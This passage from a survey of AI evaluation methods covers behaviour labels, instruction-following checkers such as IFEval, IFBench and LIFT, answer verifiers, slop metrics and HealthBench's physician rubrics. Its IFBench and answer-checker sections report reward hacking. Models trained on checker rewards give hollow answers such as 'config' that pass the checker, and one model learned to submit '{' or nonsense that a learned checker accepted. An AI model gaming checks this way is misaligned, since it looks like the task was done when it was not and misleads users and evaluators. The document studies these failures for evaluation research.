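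Each person marked about 101 replies as self-contradictions, and they agreed on about 45, for an F1 of 0.44. ChatGPT marked 250, of which only about 36 matched either person's labels, for an F1 of 0.21.

Such errors distort ABC-Eval's behaviour rates. ChatGPT labelled 43% of replies as ignoring the user, while people labelled 10% that way. It labelled too few replies as contradicting the user, 5% compared with people's 9%. Because the errors go in both directions, a single correction factor for all the behaviours would not fix them.

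*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested newer judges, including GPT-5 and o3. It adapted eight of the behaviours into yes-or-no labels for whole conversations and added an overall rating from 1 to 5. The test set has 600 conversations in six languages, with a language model playing the user. Annotation took an estimated four hours per 100 conversations, or 2.4 minutes each, much less than ABC-Eval. But these conversations averaged only about nine turns, and one label per conversation cannot show whether a problem occurred once or five times.

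In English, alpha was 0.74 for factual errors and 0.48 for lack of empathy, but only 0.28 for repetition. The overall rating had an alpha of 0.47, so a behaviour label is not automatically more reliable than an opinion. The language models came close to people at detecting factual errors and repetition, but even the best had an F1 below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense, which often have no obvious sign in the wording.

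Some recent evaluations apply the same approach to new behaviours. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used three language-model judges to check 4,800 messages for 13 human-like behaviours. Each judge labelled every message three times for each behaviour, and its most frequent answer counted as its vote. The majority vote among the three judges decided the label.

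In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used behaviour labels to study how chatbots respond to people with delusions. They took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm and had current models write new replies at each point. The replies did not affect the rest of the conversation, so every model faced the same messages. GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 on behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, and a separate cut-off for each behaviour turned the score into a yes or no. As in ABC-Eval, the result was the percentage of replies showing the behaviour.

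The rates showed differences that a single safety score could hide. GPT-5.4 mini showed delusional behaviour less often than the larger GPT-5.4, at 11.2% of replies against 15.6%, but it discouraged harm less often. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1% when users expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

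The judge matched human labels 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The published margins of error come from resampling the data and do not account for the judge's consistent mistakes, so differences of a few points between models should be interpreted cautiously.

A moderate kappa may also reflect a label that people find difficult. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how models respond when users disagree with them, compared a language-model judge with an expert and the expert with a second expert. For the label describing the outcome of a disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts. A stronger judge model would probably help little with this label until the researchers define it more clearly.

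## Programs that check instructions: IFEval and its successors

A person or a language model has to interpret each reply before giving it a behaviour label. A benchmark can avoid that step by testing only what a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses programs instead of human raters to check whether models follow instructions such as "write at least 25 sentences".

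Zhou and colleagues argue that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce because the result depends on the rater. Language-model judges are faster, but a weak judge gives misleading scores. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", are too vague for any judge to determine exactly whether a text follows them. IFEval therefore includes only instructions that a simple deterministic program can verify. Later papers call such an instruction a constraint, to distinguish it from the main request.

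The benchmark has 25 types of constraint. Some concern length, such as a minimum number of sentences or a maximum number of words. Others require or forbid particular words, or ask for an answer in one language, in capital letters, without commas, or in JSON format. To write the prompts, the team added one to three random constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. This produced 541 prompts. Building the benchmark took a good deal of human work, but using it to check another model's outputs costs almost nothing.

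### Strict and loose checks

A simple program can misjudge whether a response meets even a simple constraint. Suppose a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. Chatbots usually mark bold type with two asterisks on each side of the words. A reader sees the right ending, but a program that compares characters fails the response because of the asterisks.

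IFEval's strict check tests the output as it stands. Its loose check also tests edited versions, using three possible edits:

- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type
- removing the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, in case it is a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The program can make or skip each edit, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. The output passes if any version meets the constraint. In the email example, the version without asterisks passes. If the model had also added "Hope it helps." on a new line after the postscript, the version with both edits would pass.

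The loose check can also pass responses that violate the instruction. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 108, including 12 in the first line, the version without that line has 96 words and passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore publish both results and treat the loose one as a supplement.

IFEval calculates accuracy in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that a model meets, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it meets every constraint. Suppose a model meets two of the three constraints in one prompt and the only constraint in another. Its instruction-level accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its prompt-level accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 50%.

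The original results, from 2023, show how much these choices matter.

| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

The gap between GPT-4 and PaLM 2 Small is 34 points by the first measure and 26 by the last. The loose check raised PaLM 2 Small's prompt-level score by 3.9 points and GPT-4's by 2.4. Some of the extra passes were correct answers that the strict check had failed, and some may have been real violations, but the scores don't show how many of each there were.

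### The missing question

IFEval's checkers don't test how well the model answered the main request. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a wrong name would score the same as the right one. Another prompt asks the model to repeat the request and then give a funny name for a new time zone. The program checks the repetition but not whether the name is funny.

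This is the first kind of nuance that rules can lose, a quality that no criterion covers. The omission was deliberate and does no harm if people read the score as a measure of one narrow skill, but it becomes a problem when they take the score to measure instruction-following in general or when developers train models to raise it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints: IFBench

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some very small ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types and 300 prompts. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every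 question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

The lower scores alone don't prove overfitting, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints. A training experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's types of constraint but with different numbers, for instance sentence limits between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model scored consistently lower than models whose training had included the test's range. A model can therefore learn to satisfy "at most 30 sentences" without fully learning to obey a sentence limit.

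The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This trains the model to satisfy the benchmark's labelling rule. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language-model judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

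Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that models trained on checkers tended to prioritize the constraint over the request. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Many models would write a usable recipe and break the rule, while those trained on checkers would tend to obey the rule but write a worse recipe.

### Full marks for poor answers

Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured this trade-off in current models in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026). They compared each model's IFBench score with the quality of its answers to the main request. To measure quality, they averaged ratings from 1 to 10 given by three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

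Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models in a follow-up comparison answered well without the constraints, so weaker ability doesn't explain the difference. Adding the constraints lowered quality most for the models that satisfied the most of them. In one case, the judges gave an explanation by DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the checker but got 2.00 from the judges.

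An overall rating thus revealed a failure that the checkers could not detect, although the rating came from language models rather than people. The judges may penalise short answers too heavily, because their instructions mention depth and creativity. Some constraints also make a full answer impossible, as in the tiramisu example, and so cause part of the fall in quality. The constraint doesn't explain the poor quality of DeepSeek's reply, because a good explanation can easily contain five numbers.

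According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes widely used comparisons of models, bases its assessment of instruction following solely on IFBench's constraint scores. A buyer who relied on that assessment could choose the model whose answers have the least substance.

Training on checkers makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations and found some extreme examples. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words with the right symbols but defined none of them. Another prompt asked what a piece of code did and prohibited using any word more than five times. The entire answer was "config". Both answers passed the checker but scored 1 out of 10 for quality.

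Their remedy, CALIF, changes the reward in training. It uses a copy of the model saved before this training to calculate the probability of each new answer, given the request without its constraints. For example, the single word "config" is a very improbable reply to a request to explain some code. The copy also answers the request with and without the constraints, and the probabilities of these two answers are the lower and upper limits, respectively, of the acceptable range. A new answer that satisfies at least one constraint receives a bonus if its probability is within this range, only the checker's reward if it is below, and nothing if it is above.

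The upper limit is necessary because models can exploit probability too. When the researchers rewarded probability directly, one model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words), and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The table gives average IFBench results for the five configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol alone rated the quality.

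| Training | Constraint score | Quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker's reward alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction that came from training on the checker's reward alone. When checker-only training turned a failed constraint into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF. Much of the apparent progress therefore came with worse answers. On three other benchmarks, which use rubrics and also assess content, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14.

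CALIF does not fix the benchmark, which would still pass "config". An evaluator has to add a separate measure of quality or include content criteria in the score.

### Constraints on one section: LIFT

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria about content. Models must write a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and meet constraints on individual sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the championships began. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament". A language-model judge, Gemma 4 31B, decides whether the section covers the required content.

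Attaching constraints to sections, which Goldstein and colleagues call scoping, lets the benchmark check that a German paragraph is in the right place, not just somewhere in the document. It also lets researchers keep one section's constraints the same while they increase the number of constraints elsewhere in the document. Each such increase lowered that section's score by an average of 5.5% for the small model GPT-5 nano and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

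Some of the benchmark's 784 tasks have no outline, and every constraint in them applies to the whole answer, as in IFEval. These tasks have far fewer constraints but were harder for most models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with outlines and 0.71 without them. It ranked first of the nine models in the main comparison on one kind of task and fifth on the other. The ranking of models can therefore change when the same types of rule apply to a different stretch of text.

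Scoping also makes the judge more accurate, since it reads one section instead of searching a whole document. The researchers compared its decisions with human labels on 305 passages, 78 of which people had failed. The judge wrongly passed 68 of the 78 when given the full documents and 45 when given only the relevant text, which is still lenient. The researchers did not choose the passages at random, so the error rate across the benchmark may differ.

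In tasks that have an outline, following it counts for 10% of the score and the other criteria count for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues expect a well-formatted document with no real content to score close to zero. This seems optimistic, because the 90% includes word counts and similar checks as well as content criteria, so such a document could still earn part of it.

But the criteria about content did make a difference in training. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain, a set of checkable constraints released with IFBench, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 while its reward reached the maximum. By the end, 38% of its answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. Training the same model on LIFT's tasks produced no such answers, and the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. LIFT and IFTrain also differ in topics and in the length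 of text they call for. Answers did not shorten sharply either when the team used a version of LIFT without outlines, which is closer to IFTrain in form.

### When the checker is wrong

The checker correctly passed "config", because the answer used no word more than five times, but that constraint was a poor measure of a good answer. With the bold postscript, by contrast, the program applies its own criterion incorrectly. Such errors can change a model's score and even its rank.

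Let p be the true pass rate, the share of outputs that really meet the criterion. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of correct outputs that the checker fails, and the false-positive rate, FP, is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. The score it reports is then:

observed score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

Suppose a checker never passes a wrong answer, so FP is 0. Model A is right 80% of the time but often writes answers in unusual formats, and the checker fails 12% of its correct answers, so its observed score is 0.80 × 0.88, or 70.4%. Model B is right 76% of the time and uses conventional formats, so the checker fails only 3% of its correct answers and its observed score is 0.76 × 0.97, or 73.7%. Model B scores more than three points higher even though it is right less often, and adding more prompts of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

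Rearranging the formula shows when this can happen:

observed score = FP + p(1 − FN − FP)

If the error rates are the same for every model, the checker shrinks the differences between models by the factor in brackets, and their order stays the same as long as that factor is above zero. The order can reverse when the rates differ between models, as they do in the example.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites typical error rates for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language-model judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Two models with true pass rates of 80% and 60% would score 71.7% and 53.8% under the rule-based checker, about 18 points apart. Under the judge, they would score 73.8% and 63.7%, about 10 points apart, which is half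 the true gap.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed score − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

For Model A, this gives 0.704 / 0.88 = 0.80. The evaluator needs separate error rates for each model, so people have to read some of the outputs that the checker passed and some that it failed.

### Answer checkers in mathematics and science

Mathematics problems should suit automatic checking because they usually have one right answer. The program extracts the final answer from a model's output and compares it with an answer key. The comparison is difficult because the same answer can take many forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

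In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o provided the reference labels, which agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (a kappa of 0.93). Precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, was above 99% for all three checkers. Recall, the share of correct answers that pass, averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the most difficult dataset. For general science questions, where units and wording vary more, one of the checkers had a recall of 47%.

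Recall was lower for the stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to difficult problems that only those models can solve and whose answers are harder to compare. A checker may therefore take the most points away from the best model, so the reversed ranking described above is a realistic danger, and one that grows as models improve.

Reports of checker error don't always use the same denominator. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that false negatives affected over 38% of the model-generated responses they studied in one mathematics dataset. Gupta and Joshi specify that this was 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses, whereas the FN in the formula is a share of correct answers. Suppose a checker passes 60 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40. If 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, the checker wrongly rejected about 15 of 75 correct answers,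 for an FN of about 20%.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of program. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for human labels by rewriting known correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. The four checker configurations tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them used the same program, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers.

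Under Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, and even a full stop after a correct answer could cause one. Another checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers because it could not process them. That checker also allowed a numerical error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

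Xin did not measure the effect on any model's benchmark score, since real models don't produce all these variations equally often. But the results show that a published accuracy means little unless the evaluators also publish the checker's version and settings. A rule that looks objective includes many small decisions about what counts as the same answer, and a careless decision can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

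Checkers for computer code tend to err in the other direction. They run a program on test cases, and a faulty program passes if none of the cases exposes its fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which running 80 times as many tests lowered pass rates on a coding benchmark by as much as 19% to 29%.

Language models can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every rejected answer, which raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. But language-model checkers can be fooled in new ways. When the team trained a model using a checker they had specially prepared to score its answers, the model learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or a string of nonsense, which the checker accepted as correct.

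### Counting the signs of "slop"

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) applied counting to the stiff, repetitive prose that readers call AI slop, which is much more subjective than whether a mathematical answer is right. The study collected 19,928 outputs by giving 18 models 112 writing tasks, including emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages, up to ten times each.

The benchmark measures four features on scales from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more slop:

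- **Length:** how far outputs exceed the task's upper word limit, on average.
- **Repeated openings:** how often a model begins its answers to the same task with the same five words. If 7 of 10 answers share an opening, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 67, because even a unique opening accounts for one answer in ten.
- **Paragraph rhythm:** how much less the length of paragraphs varies than in human writing.
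- **Stock constructions:** how often certain phrases and punctuation marks appear, compared with texts that people wrote before ChatGPT.

The researchers chose the weights for these features in the total, which are 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest total, at 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, at 40.6, mainly because it scored 91.2 for repeated openings. When the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights, Mistral Large ranked worst in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 best in 58%. None of the 500 sets gave the same full ranking as the original weights, so the order in the middle depends heavily on a subjective choice about which faults matter most.

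Small details of the arithmetic also had large effects. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for length, 19.2, largely because three of its replies ran to more than 2,000 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70. Its typical output was well under the limit, and its score would have been 8.3 if the formula had capped each output separately. Counting can also penalise good writing. In most email tasks, the most common opening was a greeting to the named recipient, which is how an email should begin. Removing greetings and headings lowered every model's score for openings but hardly changed the ranking.

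Roongta and colleagues compared the slop scores with readers' votes on a public website. Visitors saw two outputs for the same task, without the models' names, and chose the sloppier one or marked both. The votes gave each model a chess-style rating, with higher ratings for cleaner writing. If the scores and votes agreed, models with high slop scores would have low ratings, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.115, or −0.072 when comparing only the models' rank order.

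The votes are too noisy for this result to show that the counts failed. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.55 to +0.37, which is consistent with anything from moderate disagreement to moderate agreement. The researchers also simulated voting in which all the models were equally sloppy. For 15 of the 18 models, the real rating fell within the range that covered 90% of the simulated ratings. The voters were untrained, unpaid visitors, and they may have chosen the text they liked less rather than the sloppier one.

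Even a better panel might not agree on what slop is. Roongta and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs of raters labelled texts as slop or not, and agreement between them ranged from a kappa of −0.15 to 0.29. They estimate that a useful comparison would need about 4,500 balanced votes, a better method of turning votes into ratings, and around 46 models instead of 18. They also publish the four measures separately, so a developer can see that a model keeps reusing its opening lines without accepting the total as a measure of slop.

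## Physicians' rubrics applied by language models: HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, assesses the content of medical advice. A program can count the words in that advice but can't tell whether following it would cause harm. For HealthBench, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. The score therefore depends on how well the physicians wrote the criteria and how well the model applies them.

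### What the physicians wrote

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations, in which the user is sometimes a patient and sometimes a clinician. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next response. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians across 60 countries, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the physicians contributed over 11 months.

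Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the roughly 3,500 conversations used in that paper, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. One requires that advice to seek emergency care be clear and come early.

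Every criterion also belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context, and following instructions. Scores for each group can show where a system is weak. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions to test the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. In September 2026, the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

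### From points to a score

As in other rubrics with points, a response's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. A response "meets" a negative criterion when it does the harmful thing the criterion describes. Suppose a user with a cold asks about taking leftover antibiotics, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics do not treat colds | +7 | Yes |
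| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +5 | No |
| Suggests rest and fluids | +3 | Yes |
| Says that taking the leftover pills can do no harm | −8 | Yes |

The response earns 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 7 + 5 + 3 = 15, or 13%. Without the false reassurance, it would have scored 10 out of 15, or 67%.

Points can record how serious a fault is, which ABC-Eval's yes-or-no labels could not. But they also let useful content offset dangerous content. If the response had listed the warning symptoms too, it would have scored 7 out of 15 despite the false reassurance. A short response saying only that antibiotics do not treat colds would get the same score, though many physicians would surely prefer it.

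Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a case in which the penalty made the score negative. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The physicians' rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes off 10 for not telling the clinician to call for emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but did nothing else on the list, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −12%. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 68%, which is 80 percentage points higher.

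In the scoring procedure that Ravichandran and colleagues give, a negative score becomes 0. The final score depends on whether the evaluator makes this change before or after averaging. If a model scores −12% on one conversation and 68% on another, its final score is 34% if the change comes before averaging and 28% if it comes after.

A model's overall score is its average score across conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that each conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Missing one of two equally valued criteria therefore lowers the overall score ten times as much as missing one of twenty.

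The physicians could penalise only errors that they anticipated or that a general criterion about accuracy catches. Where a rubric anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of Google's overviews made such a claim, but that figure excludes dangerous claims that nobody anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this weakness by comparing the scores of original answers with the scores of versions containing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. HealthBench conversations with more criteria produced fewer ties between the two versions, but the number of criteria barely correlated (0.01) with how well the scores separated sound answers from faulty ones. Additional criteria helped at first, then the benefit levelled off, because a criterion helps only if it concerns the part of the answer that is wrong.

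### How closely the judge matches physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to judge separately whether a response meets each criterion. To test these judgements, OpenAI had physicians label 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one criterion. The physicians labelled the criterion as met in 77% of cases.

The usual measure for this comparison is macro F1. An evaluator calculates the F1 score, also used in the ABC-Eval study, once for "met" and once for "not met", and averages the two. A judge that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

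GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709 in OpenAI's test. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the cases, they found 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 among the physicians. In an oncology benchmark, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports a slightly higher score among physicians (0.625) than for the model DeepSeek-R1 (0.601). In both studies, the judge agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with one another, but neither level of agreement was very high.

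The physicians' labels cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria specific to single conversations. Some of these may be easier to apply, because they name a fact that the response either includes or omits, but others may require more medical knowledge.

### Why the physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, which corresponds to a chance-corrected kappa of roughly 0.37.

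This disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with the physicians. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, and when they disagreed, a judge could match only one of them. A perfect judge would match both physicians on the 77.5% of cases where they agreed and one of the two on the rest, so its average agreement with a physician would be 77.5% + (22.5% / 2), or about 89%. A judge can therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine than they do.

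Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variation in the labels into parts to find the source of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4%, and differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. This share includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses, since one response may plainly meet a criterion that another fails. A rough calculation from the rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed suggests that disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation.

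They then modelled the disagreement directly, and most of the obvious explanations failed:

- **The criterion.** Knowing which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria with more value-laden wording divided physicians slightly more.
- **Unusual physicians.** Removing the labels of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.
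- **Medical specialty.** None of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly.
- **The text.** A program that had the full text of the conversation, response and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations left out important context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved questions that medicine has not settled. The rate of disagreement was 28.0% for conversations with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4% for those with only unsettled medical questions and 13.2% for those with neither. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe but doesn't mention having kidney disease, one physician may accept a sound general answer, while another may fail it for not asking about other conditions.

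OpenAI could reduce this disagreement by adding the missing details, but some of the conversations test whether a model asks for those details, and adding them would remove that test. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of conversations about seeking context. The potential gain is also small, because the categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

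Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the ceiling on agreement. Their data support a weaker claim, because they compared 34 existing criteria and did not rewrite any. Much of the unexplained disagreement may come from a particular response being ambiguous under a particular criterion, and a ruling on borderline cases can settle that kind of ambiguity. In the hate-speech experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal. No physician in HealthBench labelled the same case twice, so the data cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from one person's inconsistency. Some of the lasting differences, such as those in tolerance of risk, may be as informative as those between the hate-speech raters.

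### Clearer rules for judges: Han and Kim

Language-model judges also disagree with one another. A team might treat these disagreements as a sign that a rule is unclear, and so find and rewrite unclear rules without paying anyone for new labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether this works.

The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored outputs from three datasets that already had human labels. SummEval contributed 400 news summaries, which three experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. HealthBench contributed 1,000 of the cases that physicians had labelled. USR contributed 360 chatbot replies, which three people had rated on six qualities.

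The procedure first split the rubrics into 75 clauses. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the data, and a program selected the clauses on which they disagreed most, up to five for each quality but never more than half of that quality's clauses. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each selected clause without seeing any human labels. It used the disputed outputs, the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

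Any edit that adds detail or examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same model edited an equal number of clauses (23) chosen at random from those the program had not selected. The judges compared six versions of the rubrics on the remaining data. This took 129,770 requests and cost about $237, or a fifth of a cent per request.

Han and Kim measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha. They decided in advance that a gain would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using a different statistic for each dataset. For SummEval they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that the judges and experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the judges and experts put 75% of pairs in the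 same order.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Gain over the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more (alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646), while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. The judges' disagreements had therefore correctly identified the clauses they read differently. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the confidence interval for the change (−0.037 to 0.021) leaves room for a small improvement or decline.

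Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. Suppose a clause says that a summary should include only important information, and the judges disagree over whether background counts. Rewriting the clause can settle the question, so that all five judges give the same answer. But the editing model doesn't know which reading the experts had in mind, so it may choose the wrong one. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits than after the edits to disputed clauses, although every confidence interval included zero.

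The edits produced no meaningful gain on HealthBench or USR. The HealthBench test was weak because the program had selected only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the cases. None of the five had suitable examples, so the edits changed only the wording. Agreement with physicians appeared to fall, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

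The instructions around a criterion may matter more than its wording. The judges' majority vote had a macro F1 of 0.619 against the physicians with OpenAI's official grading prompt, and 0.681 with Han and Kim's simpler format. Han and Kim had not planned this comparison. They also found a mistake that may help to explain such differences. A response meets one of the criteria only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked questions, then recorded the criterion as met, using "met" to mean that the response contained questions.

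The plan also included having programs check some clauses, which would have removed the judges' disagreement on them. But Claude Opus 5.5 could not match any of the 75 clauses to a program. The four available programs checked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting and word overlap with the source, none of which can show whether a summary is coherent or medical advice is safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when programs check part of a rubric. Testing that would require more programs or a rubric with more countable criteria.

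The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the edits may have suited the way Claude models read. Agreement might have risen less with a more varied panel.

Consistency within a single judge is even weaker evidence of validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, whose scores correlated almost perfectly with one another. Both judges were old and weak, and stronger ones would do better, but repeating the evaluation would not have revealed how poorly they agreed with people.

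### Examples that carry people's standards

Other changes to a rubric do bring model judges' scores closer to human ones. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared existing human scores with those GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave using several versions of the same rubrics. Some of the scored texts were school essays, which people had rated both overall and on separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. The others were responses to instructions, which three experts had rated overall and checked against a list of yes-or-no requirements.

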